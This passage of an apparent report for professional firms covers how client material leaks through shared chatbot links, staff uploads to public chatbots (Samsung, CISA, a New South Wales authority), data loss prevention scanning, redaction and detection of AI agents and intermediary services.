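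A shared Claude or ChatGPT page closes as soon as the user switches off its link, but it can stay online after it disappears from search results. Nolan found that many of the Claude links that had disappeared from Google still worked on 27 July for anyone who had saved them, and 404 Media found the same with ChatGPT links a year earlier. People tend to forget old links, and OpenAI's have no expiry date. Deleting a chat closes its link, but locking the chat does not.

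A search engine can keep listing a page after it has been taken down, as may have happened with Translate.com. Anthropic refers users to a Google tool for removing outdated results, but removal from Google does not affect Bing or DuckDuckGo. Unsharing a chat does not unpublish artifacts, the documents created in it, so they must be unpublished separately.

Users cannot delete copies of their shared conversations that other people hold. If a recipient continued a shared ChatGPT conversation, a copy stays in the recipient's account even after the user deletes the link. The researcher behind 404 Media's dataset has nearly 100,000 conversations, and nobody knows how many other people made similar collections.

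Mark Graham, the director of the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, told Digital Digging in August 2025 that OpenAI had not asked for its shared links to be excluded and that he would probably honour such a request. By then, OpenAI had got nearly 50,000 conversations removed from Google. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* later reported that conversations from several chatbots were readable in the archive. The archive does not save every shared chat, but if it has saved one, deleting the shared link removes the original and leaves the archived copy.

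A firm that discovers a shared client document also needs to know who could have read it. Mishcon de Reya recommends keeping the addresses, screenshots and logs before asking for removal, because the firm will need them to work out what was accessible and for how long.

### Settings for business accounts

Business accounts now offer much tighter control over links than personal ones, although the defaults differ between products and sometimes within one product.

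| Account | Who can open a shared link | What an administrator can change |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Business | Members of the same workspace | Cannot turn sharing off for everyone |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Members of the same workspace | Can turn sharing off |
| Claude Team and Enterprise, chats | Members of the organisation | Can turn sharing off, or allow email invitations to outsiders (off by default) |
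| Claude Team and Enterprise, artifacts | Members of the organisation, plus any outsiders invited by email | Can allow links that anyone can open; outside email invitations start on for Team and off for Enterprise |
| Gemini in Google Workspace, public chat links | Anyone with the link | Can allow these links (off by default) |
| Gemini in Google Workspace, sharing through Google Drive | Whoever the organisation's Drive rules allow | Can turn this off (on by default) |

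According to OpenAI's *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business*, an outsider who opens a link shared from a ChatGPT Business workspace lands on the ChatGPT home page and sees a message that they have no access. If the associate had used such an account, the colleague could have posted the link on any forum without exposing the merger agreement.

Shared links can also expose client material to colleagues who should not see it. Law firms often have to keep one team's files from another, for instance when they act for two competitors. OpenAI warns that a workspace link can include messages added after the chat was shared, but its *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ (Enterprise Version)* says the opposite. It is safer to assume that later messages will be visible. An associate who shares a chat about one client and then uses the same chat for another may be showing the second client's material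 to the first client's team.

Claude's older artifacts, which people made inside a chat, carry a similar risk. When a Team or Enterprise user shares one, viewers also get the files attached to that chat, according to Anthropic's *Share artifacts*. Someone who shares a one-page table of deadlines could therefore also share the contract it came from. By default, Claude also lets members share chats with the whole organisation, a setting that a firm with internal barriers would want to switch off. Enterprise administrators can export logs of who shared what.

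Google has separate settings for sharing Gemini chats through public links and through Google Drive. In March 2026 it gave Workspace administrators control over public links, which are off by default (Google, 2026). In April it added sharing through Drive, which is on by default and follows the organisation's existing rules for Drive files (Google, 2026). A firm that lets staff share Drive documents with clients may therefore have allowed outside sharing of Gemini chats without anyone deciding to. Turning public links off later does not disable existing links, which work until users delete them (Google, *Turn Conversation sharing on or off*).

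These settings apply only to accounts the firm administers. To find links that staff created on personal accounts, Mishcon de Reya suggests checking browser histories and collaboration platforms for Claude URLs. This works only on systems the firm can search.

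## Staff uploads to public chatbots

Sharing a link to a chatbot conversation involves a decision to show it to somebody. More often, presumably, an employee just pastes a document into a chatbot, uses the answer and forgets about the conversation. The employer may never find out, though Samsung Electronics did in 2023, and the US government's cybersecurity agency and a public authority in the Australian state of New South Wales did in 2025.

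Only the Australian case is strictly shadow AI, which is staff use of AI tools that their organisation has not approved. Samsung had just allowed its engineers to use ChatGPT, and the American official had an exemption from his department's block. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) nevertheless discusses Samsung under that heading.

### Samsung, March 2023

Samsung had blocked ChatGPT at work for fear of leaks. On 11 March 2023, its semiconductor division lifted the block so that staff could get to know the technology, but warned them not to enter private information. Within 20 days, employees had entered company information three times, according to Jeong (2023) in *Concerns turned into reality... As soon as Samsung Electronics unlocks ChatGPT*.

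One employee was getting an error from a program that downloads equipment measurements from a database, so he copied all its source code into ChatGPT and asked for a fix. Another entered code that identifies defective equipment and calculates yield (the share of chips that work) and asked ChatGPT to optimise it. A third recorded a meeting on a smartphone, transcribed it with Clova, an app from the Korean internet company Naver, and asked ChatGPT to write the minutes. The contents of that meeting therefore reached Naver as well as OpenAI, although the alarm was only about OpenAI.

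Samsung identified the uploads itself, but Jeong does not explain how. The company began investigating the employees and limited each question to 1,024 bytes, about a thousand characters of code or roughly 340 characters of Korean. The limit would have stopped anyone pasting in a whole program at once, but a sentence about an unannounced takeover would still have fit.

By the end of April 2023, Samsung had banned generative AI tools. It explained in a memo that data on outside servers is hard to retrieve and delete and might reach other users (Carrier Management, 2023). It threatened to dismiss staff who broke its security rules, but later called the ban temporary (Fortune, 2023).

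The worry about deletion was reasonable at the time. Dark Reading's *Samsung Engineers Feed Sensitive Data to ChatGPT, Sparking Workplace AI Warnings* quotes OpenAI's user guide, in which the company told users it was "not able to delete specific prompts from your history". Samsung also could not have avoided the problem by buying ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI did not start selling until that August.

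Nobody has identified an outsider who obtained the code or the minutes. Asia News Network's *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak* reported that it was unclear whether the information had reached other ChatGPT users, and that Samsung was building its own tool for translating, summarising and coding.

Three years later Samsung decided that its own tools were not enough. In June 2026 its phone and appliance division announced that employees could use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini Enterprise, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* (2026). The division had first tested the candidates with about 2,500 employees, according to Herald Business' *DX division to launch ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude on Friday*. Ten days later OpenAI announced in *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) that all of Samsung's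 staff in Korea, including the semiconductor engineers, would get ChatGPT Enterprise.

A Samsung engineer who pastes faulty code into a business account still sends it to OpenAI, but Samsung controls the account, and OpenAI does not train on business customers' content by default.

### An exemption at the top of CISA

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend US government networks against hackers. It is part of the Department of Homeland Security, which bars most of its employees from ChatGPT. Madhu Gottumukkala, who had led CISA as acting director since May 2025, got permission to use it. Unnamed officials told Politico that he uploaded contracting documents to the public version that summer, according to The Independent's *Trump’s head of cyber security uploaded ‘sensitive’ materials to a public ChatGPT*.

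The documents were marked "for official use only", meaning sensitive and not for release, but they were not classified. The uploads set off automated alerts. In August, senior officials reviewed whether the uploads had harmed government systems. The department has not published the result.

Marci McCarthy, CISA's director of public affairs, confirmed the permission and called the use "short-term and limited". In her quoted remarks, she did not address what Gottumukkala had uploaded, so the account of the uploads relies on the unnamed officials. McCarthy said Gottumukkala last used ChatGPT in mid-July, but Hansen, a reporter at the government technology site MeriTalk, notes that Politico dated some alerts to the first week of August. Both can be right only if some alerts came weeks after the uploads.

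No report identifies an outsider who saw the files. On 5 February 2026 Senator Charles Grassley wrote to Gottumukkala to request copies of them and the findings of the review, and to ask whether anyone had asked OpenAI to remove them (Grassley, 2026). He was right to ask about removal, because unless somebody had deleted the files, they may still have been on OpenAI's servers half a year after the upload.

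Three weeks later the department moved Gottumukkala to a post at its headquarters, according to Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026). The move is weak evidence of how seriously the department took the upload, because Cybersecurity Dive describes several other controversies involving him, including a polygraph test that he reportedly failed (he disputes this) and his efforts to remove the agency's chief information officer.

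The department already had a safer tool in its own chatbot, DHSChat, which keeps employees' inputs on federal networks, according to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*. If Gottumukkala had used it, OpenAI would have received nothing. Law firms could easily repeat this mistake by blocking ChatGPT for associates but making exceptions for senior partners, who see the most sensitive files.

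### A spreadsheet from New South Wales

The NSW Reconstruction Authority runs the Resilient Homes Program, through which people in the flood-hit Northern Rivers region can apply to have their homes bought or made more flood-resistant. Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a contractor uploaded a spreadsheet with ten columns and more than 12,000 rows of applicants' data to ChatGPT. According to the Authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*, it contained personal information about 2,031 people, including contact details, dates of birth, health information and some comments on their finances, but no bank details or passport numbers.

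Kristie Clarke, an executive director at the authority, told a parliamentary hearing that the contractor had downloaded the file from one of the program's systems and put it into a personal ChatGPT account, against government policy, and that internal IT monitoring detected the upload (Butcher, 2026, *New details emerge on RA data breach*). Neither the authority's statement nor Butcher's article explains what the contractor wanted ChatGPT to do with the data.

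Finding out what the file contained was apparently harder than detecting it. The contractor first handed over the wrong files, so the authority had to ask several times. Forensic analysts then went through the rows. The responsible minister, Janelle Saffin, was not formally told until 7 July, and applicants were told in October, seven months after the upload.

Some of this delay occurred because the contractor used a personal account, which the authority could not open. An administrator could probably have retrieved the conversation and the file from an enterprise account without the contractor's help.

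In its first statement, *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach*, the authority said that up to 3,000 people might be affected and that it could not rule out that the data had become public. Within days, Mumford (2025) reported a more reassuring analysis in *Data breach analyses reveals no shared files*. The authority now says there is no evidence that the data is online or that any third party has accessed it, and considers the risk of misuse low.

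The NSW Reconstruction Authority's public register of breaches lists the time for which the information was available as "Ongoing". OpenAI may still have had a copy in March 2026, when the authority published the entry, even if no stranger had ever read it. The register has one field for exposure, so it does not distinguish between OpenAI holding a copy and a stranger reading it.

The authority has since introduced controls to block uploads of personal information to AI tools, and it has limited manual downloads from its core systems. The limit on downloads may be the better measure, because a contractor who cannot take 12,000 rows out of the system cannot upload them to ChatGPT or a file-sharing site.

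### Less is public about professional firms

Less evidence is available about law, accounting and consulting firms. The SRA and the Upper Tribunal have both criticised lawyers' use of public AI tools for client material, but neither has published an account as detailed as the Australian one, which includes dates, a row count and the number of people affected.

The small number of public reports from firms is weak evidence that they have fewer such incidents. The New South Wales authority had to keep a public register by law. A law firm that finds a client's contract in an associate's ChatGPT history can usually deal with the client and the regulator in private, and neither has much reason to publicise it. A smaller firm may not monitor chatbot use, and so may not know of any incidents to report.

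### Why staff do it

All three Samsung employees wanted help with routine work: fixing an error, improving some code and writing up a meeting. In *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) describe similar tasks at companies and public bodies that run Australia's communications, energy and water services, where staff used public chatbots mostly to draft, summarise and research, and sometimes to write code.

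The researchers interviewed 32 people from 27 organisations between December 2025 and April 2026, for 45 to 60 minutes each. Most were executives, senior managers or heads of technology teams. The study therefore records what managers know or suspect about their staff, and one manager's estimate of use, "close to 80 or 90% of people", is a guess. Frontline workers might have given different reasons. The researchers recruited through professional networks and did not aim for a representative sample.

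Managers at 26 of the 27 organisations described unapproved AI use as common. They attributed this to saved time, easy access ("Everybody has Gemini on their phone"), and executives whose enthusiasm for AI sounded like permission. Approved tools were late or expensive. Some operators plan their spending in cycles of four or five years, which can delay the purchase of an approved chatbot.

Few managers thought their staff had meant any harm. Many employees did not know what counted as sensitive, or which tools their employer allowed. Even administrators with special access rights used unapproved tools, and one interviewee admitted using one to prepare a technical report.

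Several managers were reassured that the uploaded material contained no customer data. Professional firms cannot reason this way, because nearly every useful document in a law firm belongs to a client or is about one.

Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 global survey of 48,000 people. Of the employees surveyed, 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it.

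These numbers are easy to misread. Policy breaches include much more than uploading confidential documents, and some employers ban AI even for harmless tasks. People also hide their use of AI because they fear looking lazy or replaceable. The figures are self-reported, so employees who distrusted the survey's promise of confidentiality may have understated what they do. The survey does show that a firm that asks its staff whether they use AI should expect many false answers.

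### Bans and approved tools

Samsung first tried warning staff, but the warning failed within three weeks, even though many of them saw the danger. In a survey that Samsung ran in April 2023, 65% of respondents thought such tools posed a security risk, although news of the uploads may have raised that figure. Written rules have also failed elsewhere. Most of the Danish employers whose staff put citizens' data into public AI tools had guidelines, and the New South Wales contractor was breaking an existing policy.

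Most of the Australian managers nevertheless made training central to their approach, often prioritising it over technical restrictions. Their courses covered sensitive data but rarely mentioned unapproved tools, so an employee could learn that a contract is confidential without learning that it shouldn't be put into a personal ChatGPT account.

The case for blocking is stronger than the interviewees allowed. The only organisation that reported no shadow AI had blocked unapproved tools early. The reported upload at the Department of Homeland Security was made under an exemption, so it isn't evidence that the block failed. A block also stops the most ordinary kind of upload, by someone at a work computer hurrying to finish a document.

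The argument against relying on a block is that staff can get around it with their phones. One manager pointed out that anyone can photograph a screen, and others feared that a ban would push use onto personal devices, which the employer can't monitor. The organisation that reported no shadow AI may have been unable to detect it. Canale and Soulis also cite a mathematical model of governance in which prohibition barely changes the risk. Such a model depends heavily on how many employees its designers assume will evade the ban, so it adds little to the managers' testimony.

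Many of the Australian organisations supplied an approved tool instead, most often Microsoft Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. One manager reasoned that staff given no tools would "find a way to get the tools". Some organisations blocked the public chatbots only after the approved one was ready. Managers thought this reduced unapproved use but did not end it. Staff had got used to ChatGPT before any policy existed, and some found the approved tool worse.

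The global survey had similar results. Of the employees who used AI at work, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer, so at least 12% of them used both.

The quality of the approved tool probably matters a good deal. Samsung had its own AI and still bought the three services its staff would have chosen. A director preferred ChatGPT even though DHSChat was available. If a firm's in-house assistant is clumsy, staff are likely to put client documents into a better product.

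Who gets an account also matters. The New South Wales contractor was temporary, and organisations often give licences to temporary staff, freelancers and secondees last, even though they handle the same files as everyone else. Without an approved tool, they can follow the policy only by doing by hand what their permanent colleagues do quickly with AI.

None of this evidence is experimental. The Australian study did not compare similar organisations with and without a ban, and managers who had just paid for Copilot had reason to think it was working. On the present evidence, the best course is to supply a good approved tool to everyone who handles client documents, and then block public chatbots on work computers, with no exemptions for rank. A firm could test each step by counting uploads to public chatbots for a month before and after it, though the count would miss uploads from phones.

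Samsung found in March 2023 that approving a tool does not by itself protect confidential material. Its engineers had permission to use ChatGPT, but the company had no contract limiting what OpenAI could do with their code. An approved tool needs better terms on storage and training, or has to run on the firm's own machines.

### An upload is not a publication

News reports often treat text typed into a chatbot as if it were on the open web. TechRadar's *Samsung bans ChatGPT use after employee leak* reported that Samsung's secrets had been "leaked online". The Independent suggested that data entered into ChatGPT could be exposed to its nearly one billion users. Saffin, the New South Wales minister, spoke more carefully of files in "the so-called public domain".

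Other users cannot search the provider's servers, and the model does not learn from a conversation as it happens, so code pasted into a chatbot one day cannot appear in another user's answer the next day by either route.

Samsung's code could surface in a later model's output, but only if OpenAI included the conversation in its training data and the model could reproduce the code closely after probably being trained on it only once. A competitor would then have to enter a prompt that elicited the code, and be able to tell it from plausible code the model had made up.

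Text shared with ChatGPT no longer becomes training data if the user opts out, although security analysts told Dark Reading in 2023 that it always did. They also said that someone could later extract the text with the right prompts, but this is much harder than it sounds. Extraction is easier for text that many people paste, such as a firm's standard clauses, but such text is rarely the most secret.

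A stored copy still carries more ordinary risks. The provider's staff, someone with a stolen password or a court may gain access to it, and in some courts the client may also lose legal privilege because of the upload. A copy in a personal account stays there after the employee leaves, out of the employer's reach.

"No evidence of access" is also a weaker reassurance than it sounds. Cyber Security NSW, the state's cybersecurity agency, has been monitoring the internet and the dark web (sites that ordinary browsers and search engines do not reach) for the applicants' data. This would probably find a copy that someone had posted or offered for sale, but not one that a thief had taken from the contractor's account and kept private.

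An employer that discovers an upload should get a copy of the conversation and the file before anyone deletes them, because it will need to know whose data they contained. The employee should then delete both from the chatbot account. If the account is personal, the employer depends on the employee for each step.

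## Scanning, blocking and redacting prompts

Automated monitoring detected the uploads at the US cybersecurity agency and the New South Wales authority, but by then the files had reached OpenAI. Data loss prevention (DLP) software can act earlier by inspecting outgoing text and files. When the content looks confidential, it warns the user, blocks the transfer or logs it. Companies used DLP long before chatbots existed, mostly on email, file transfers and cloud storage, according to Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026*.

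Whether it would have stopped the associate from pasting the merger agreement depends on how it recognises confidential text.

### Recognising a confidential document

Microsoft sells a DLP product called Purview, and Microsoft describes four detection methods for it.

Pattern-matching software looks for text in a known format, such as a payment card number or a US Social Security number. It takes little effort to set up because the rules come with the product. But a merger agreement may contain no such number outside its payment clause, so an associate could paste nearly all of it without setting off an alert.

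**Exact data match.** The software compares outgoing text with a list that the organisation supplies, such as its customers' account numbers. A law firm could load its clients' names. The software would then flag an agreement pasted into a prompt if it contained a client's name exactly as listed, but it would miss a prompt that referred only to "the Stuttgart company". If a client is a well-known bank, the software would also flag an employee's question about the bank's opening hours.

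To use document fingerprinting, an organisation uploads a blank form, and the software computes a short code from its wording to identify other documents made from the same form. Microsoft gives the example of a patent template, which lets the software detect completed patent forms being sent out. A law firm could fingerprint its standard share purchase agreement, but that would not help with a draft written by the other side's lawyers. The software cannot check password-protected files, files over 4 MB or files that contain only images, as many scanned contracts do. It may also miss a document that leaves out part of the original form, so it would probably not detect an associate pasting in only the warranties.

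A classifier is a machine-learning model that the organisation trains on examples of its own documents. Microsoft recommends classifiers for contracts, whose wording and structure vary. Microsoft's *Use trainable classifiers for complex content* recommends them more generally for proprietary content that the built-in rules cannot reliably detect.

A classifier can recognise a contract but cannot determine from the wording whether it is secret. A merger agreement might be highly confidential one day and published on a stock exchange's website a few days later. Microsoft suggests combining signals, for example a classifier for contracts with another for documents about a particular project. Someone would have to train the project classifier before the associate started work, which is realistic for a large merger but not for a probate file. A confidentiality label on the document is more direct,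 but it works only if staff apply it and other software follows it, which Microsoft 365 Copilot has not always done.

### In the browser or on the network

Microsoft says Purview can check what a user types or pastes into the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and DeepSeek in the Edge browser, and block it before it leaves the browser. If this works, the provider never receives the text, so it has no copy that an outsider could find.

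Microsoft illustrates the method with a policy for a finance team. The browser blocks any prompt that contains a bank account number, and the security team gets an email about each match. The policy begins in simulation mode, which records matches without blocking prompts. It covers only computers the employer manages. Staff could get around it by switching browsers, so a blocking policy also stops them from opening Firefox, or Chrome without an up-to-date Microsoft extension.

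The organisation can instead route its internet traffic through a gateway that inspects it, which also covers other browsers and desktop apps. Chatbot traffic is encrypted, so the gateway has to decrypt it, check it and encrypt it again. This works only on devices set up to trust the gateway.

In the setup Microsoft describes, the gateway sends suspected matches to Purview "asynchronously", meaning separately from the traffic itself, so an alert may arrive after the prompt has gone. If the organisation turns on content capture, Purview also receives the user's conversation with the AI app. A law firm that does this gives Microsoft another copy of client material, and it needs contract terms, a retention period and limits on which administrators can open that copy.

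### What gets past the scanner

A scanner, like a block on chatbots, misses anything that staff photograph with a personal phone or retype on a home laptop.

Paraphrasing is harder to deal with because it can get past scanning even on a monitored computer. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) notes that people can easily evade rule-based detectors by rewording, while broader rules produce costly false alarms. Users can also evade detection unintentionally. A lawyer who asks how a client could leave a contract with its only chip supplier may reveal the most sensitive fact in the file without including a name or number for the software to find.

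Long conversations cause a similar problem. Akamai points out that information can be spread over dozens of exchanges that each look harmless. One prompt might mention the industry, another the price and a third the closing date. A scanner that judges each prompt separately would let all three through.

Raz and colleagues propose moving the check to the provider. The organisation hides an identifier in the text of a document, for instance by replacing ordinary spaces with lookalike characters. When someone uploads or pastes the text, the provider's filter detects the identifier and blocks the text before the model processes it. In their tests, the filter recovered the identifier every time after ordinary handling and clean-up of the text, with no false positives. The filter does not have to judge what a document means, but the method works only with providers that agree to run it, and photographing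 or retyping the text removes the hidden characters.

### Why most alerts can be false

A detector can be fairly accurate and still be wrong most of the times it raises an alert. At a hypothetical firm, staff send 20,000 prompts a day, and 2% of them, or 400, contain confidential material. The detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other 19,600. It raises 360 correct alerts and 980 false ones, so only about 27% of its alerts are correct. It also misses 40 confidential prompts.

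Catching more confidential prompts would barely raise the share of alerts that are real. Even if the software caught all 400, that share would be only 29%. Cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% of harmless prompts would raise it to 65%, even with no improvement in the catch rate.

If the firm blocks every flagged prompt, it interrupts legitimate work 980 times a day. Checking every alert by hand, at two minutes each, would take almost 45 hours a day. False blocks also give staff a reason to switch to their phones, so frequent false alarms might even increase the amount of client material that reaches public AI tools.

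A warning takes the user a few seconds and leaves the decision to someone who may know whether the contract is still secret. It should work well on staff who hadn't thought about confidentiality, and the Australian managers believed few of their staff meant any harm. But people who find that three out of four warnings are wrong will soon click through them.

It therefore makes sense to block only on rules that are seldom wrong, such as an exact match with the names in a live deal, and to warn on the rest. Microsoft's settings support this by letting an administrator require a minimum number of matches before a rule takes effect. A firm can estimate its own false alarm rate by running a rule in simulation mode for a few weeks and reading a sample of what it would have stopped.

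### How much confidential text do staff paste?

The 2% in the example is a guess, and the published figures are much higher. The most widely quoted ones come from LayerX and Cyberhaven, which both sell software to control what employees put into AI tools.

The claim that 77% of employees paste data into generative AI tools comes from LayerX's *Enterprise AI and SaaS Data Security Report 2025* (2025). LayerX makes a browser extension and based the figure on what it recorded at its own customers, but it does not give the number of customers or users. The report also found that only 45% of employees use AI, so the 77% can only be a share of AI users, which is how TechRadar's *Watch out* reads it. About 35% of all employees would then paste something, and the pasted text could be from a public website rather than confidential.

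LayerX reports that 22% pasted sensitive data, which it defined as data containing personal information or payment card details. That is between 8% and 10% of all employees, depending on whether the 22% refers to people who paste or to everyone who uses AI.

The figure changed as others repeated it. OECD's *Widespread Corporate Data Leaks via ChatGPT Use by Employees* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident database that the OECD does not treat as its official view, reports that 77% of employees paste *sensitive* data. The headline of Underhill's *77% of Employees Share Company Secrets on ChatGPT, Report Warns* (2025) makes a similar claim, but in the article the 77% is ChatGPT's share of chatbot visits, and only about 18% of employees paste anything.

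Cyberhaven's *Majority of Corporate AI Tools Present Critical Data Security Risks* (2025) reports that 34.8% of the corporate data employees put into AI tools is sensitive, up from 10.7% two years earlier. The announcement is based on the AI use of 7 million workers but does not define "sensitive". The largest categories were source code and research material, so LayerX's definition would have left out much of what Cyberhaven counted.

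Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026) found that 39.7% of interactions with AI tools at 222 companies involved sensitive data. It counts data as sensitive if the customer's own rules mark it so, and excludes customers that mark everything. The percentage can therefore rise because customers tighten their rules, even if staff behave as before. The earlier figure of 34.8% measured the amount of data instead of interactions, so the two figures do not show an increase.

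LayerX's *State of AI Usage Report 2026* (2026) found sensitive data, mostly personal information, in 6.48% of AI conversations, about a sixth of Cyberhaven's figure. The two companies also disagree about the use of personal accounts, which is much easier to define than sensitive data. LayerX found that 62% of work conversations with ChatGPT went through personal accounts, while Cyberhaven put personal accounts at 32% of ChatGPT use. Their customers or their methods must differ a good deal.

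The definition chosen greatly affects how useful a DLP system looks. The table applies the detector from the example to 20,000 prompts and treats the companies' figures as if they were shares of prompts.

| Share of prompts that are confidential | Real alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (the example) | 360 | 980 | 27% |
| 6.48% (LayerX) | 1,166 | 935 | 56% |
| 39.7% (Cyberhaven) | 7,146 | 603 | 92% |

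Under Cyberhaven's definition, a tool that blocked every flagged prompt would seldom block one by mistake, but it would stop more than a third of all AI use.

Sellers of DLP software benefit from alarming numbers, and Akamai, which republished LayerX's data in its own report, has since bought LayerX. But LayerX's data records what people did, whereas employees often hide their AI use in surveys. A less alarming comparison in LayerX's 2025 report gets little attention. LayerX found personal or payment card data in 40% of the files that staff uploaded to AI tools, about the same as the 41% for file-sharing services, which employees had been using for years.

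These figures all measure text that reached a provider, including some sent through the employer's own approved account, and none measures leaks to outsiders.

Professional firms would need a different count of sensitive conversations, because LayerX's definition includes any conversation with an email address in a signature but may exclude a legal opinion on an unannounced takeover if it names no individuals.

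### Removing the names first

Instead of blocking a prompt, a firm can remove the confidential details and send the rest. Redaction deletes the details, while pseudonymisation replaces them with stand-ins. The firm keeps a private list of what each stand-in means so it can put the real names back into the answer.

An invented clause might read:

> Brennfeld Keramik GmbH, the only German maker of ceramic seals for dialysis pumps, shall pay Dr Anke Lindholt €1.2 million if Corvane plc completes its purchase of the company by 30 June 2027.

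After software has replaced the names, the sum and the date, it reads:

> Company A, the only German maker of ceramic seals for dialysis pumps, shall pay Person 1 Amount 1 if Company B completes its purchase of the company by Date 1.

Anyone who knows the industry can still identify Company A from the description and would learn that it is for sale. Changing the description to "a manufacturer" prevents this, but a person has to notice the identifying phrase, because software that looks for names and numbers will not flag it.

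How much the answer suffers when the firm removes details from a prompt depends on the task. The model can translate the clause almost as well without them, but it needs them to tell the associate whether the bonus is unusually large or whether the purchase might raise a competition problem.

The replacement also has to happen on the firm's own computers. If an online service does it, that service becomes one more provider with the full text.

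*Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) presents a panel that combines a warning with redaction. It appears in a copy of ChatGPT's interface when the user tries to send a message that contains a name, email address, phone number, postal address, Social Security number or date of birth. The user can replace each item with a label, a vaguer version or a made-up value, or send the message unchanged. The panel reminds users that its list may be incomplete. The researchers studied it with ten computer science students, too few to show how often busy professionals would use it.

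The panel's list omits company names, prices and deal terms, which are the main secrets in a merger agreement. Its vaguer version of an address keeps the state and ZIP code, which may leave few possible matches in a small town.

### What a redacted text still gives away

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested how much a model can work out about people after they have removed the obvious clues. A total of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated their complete ChatGPT histories and stated their age group, gender and country. The researchers removed messages in which users described themselves, and asked an open-weight model, Llama 3.3, to guess all three from the rest. (Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines.)

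The model's guesses had F1 scores of 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of true cases it found. The first 5% of a person's history contained most of what the model needed to guess country and gender.

The averages don't show the model's large errors for some groups. It mistook half of the women for men and half of the Pakistani users for people from elsewhere, often Americans or Britons, and it did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. Zaman and Garimella attribute this to stereotypes, such as assuming that technical questions come from men and fluent English from Americans. A model's confident guess about who wrote a redacted text may therefore be wrong, and a wrong guess can still harm the person it identifies.

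The country score probably overstates how much information remains after redaction. In their introduction, the researchers describe removing names of people, places and organisations. But according to their methods section, they used the software that finds such names only to measure disclosure, and they removed messages with a filter that looked for statements about age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity. If place names stayed in, the model could easily have inferred the country of a user who asked about bus routes in Lagos. Brazilians who wrote in Portuguese would also have been easy to place.

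For a professional firm, the study is mainly a warning about long chat histories. Even with the names replaced in each prompt, a year's prompts from one account may show what kind of work the user does and for what kind of client.

Zaman and Garimella did not test whether a model can identify the parties to a redacted contract. That is a different problem, because the text is much shorter but the reader can compare it with company registers and trade news. A firm could test this by redacting twenty of its contracts from deals that have since become public, giving them to a model on its own machines and counting how many parties the model identifies correctly. The result would probably overstate the danger for secret deals, because the model's training data may include coverage of the public ones, but even one correct answer would show the firm which kind of identifying phrase its redaction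 software misses.

### Finding software agents

DLP in the browser is designed to check what a person pastes into a web page. An AI agent is a program that carries out actions chosen by a model, such as opening files or running commands, with the user's access rights. An associate who installs one and asks it to tidy up a deal folder may send every document in the folder to a provider without pasting anything. Browser inspection does not cover an agent that uses its own connection.

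Canale and Soulis, whose paper presents a free tool for finding such agents on Windows computers, explain why the agents are hard to detect. Agents keep a connection to an outside server open while they run commands, but so does much ordinary software, including the programs developers use to install components. For every agent, one can write what Canale and Soulis call a behavioural twin, the same program connected to a service unrelated to AI. A detector that looks only at behaviour cannot tell the two apart.

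Their tool, Agent Detector, therefore also checks which services a computer connects to, using a catalogue of 184 entries for AI services. It looks for installed AI tools and their settings files, and checks Windows' records of which programs have run. It runs every hour and does not read the content of documents or prompts.

Canale and Soulis tested Agent Detector on one workstation with 12 agents they had written, 3 AI components and 9 harmless workloads, and repeated the test five times. Two simple behaviour-based rules wrongly flagged every harmless workload that resembled an agent. Agent Detector flagged none of these and found every agent in most of the runs. A scan took about 154 milliseconds, so it should not noticeably slow a computer.

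The tool's main weakness is timing. Many AI services share internet addresses with unrelated websites because they use the same delivery network. The tool can identify these services only while Windows keeps the looked-up name in its cache, usually for one to five minutes. An agent that worked on and off showed up in about one scan in three. If each hourly scan had that chance independently of the others, the probability of detecting such an agent at least once in an eight-hour day would be about 96%, though possibly hours after it had sent the files.

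The tool misses agents that start and finish between scans, agents that run inside WSL 2 (the Linux system that Windows can run), and agents that reach the model through an undeclared relay, a server that passes requests on under another name. It doesn't cover agents that run on a provider's servers, which leave no trace on the laptop. Canale and Soulis built both the agents and the detector, and they describe the test as too small to rank detectors.

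When the tool finds an agent, it shows the user a notice and records that the user has acknowledged it. It never blocks the agent, so an associate can acknowledge the notice and let it continue. The firm also has to decide who follows up the same day, because the notice does nothing about files the provider has already received.

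## Leaks from intermediary services and trackers

DLP software can show a firm which website a prompt is going to, but not which companies the website then sends it to. Many AI tools are wrappers, which collect the user's text, pass it to another company's model through an API, and display the reply under their own name.

Suppose the law firm has blocked ChatGPT, and the associate finds a website that offers Claude, Gemini and a dozen other models for one subscription. The merger agreement goes first to the company behind that website. That company may send it directly to Anthropic, or to an aggregator, which passes requests from a single API to many providers. If the associate picks an open-weight model, the provider that runs it may not be the company that developed it. Every company that handles the request can read the whole agreement and keep a copy, under its own terms.

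### 302.ai's open storage container

302.ai is an intermediary through which customers can use ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini. In October 2026, researchers at the security news site Cybernews announced that they had found 17.6 million of 302.ai's files in a publicly accessible storage container on Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026).

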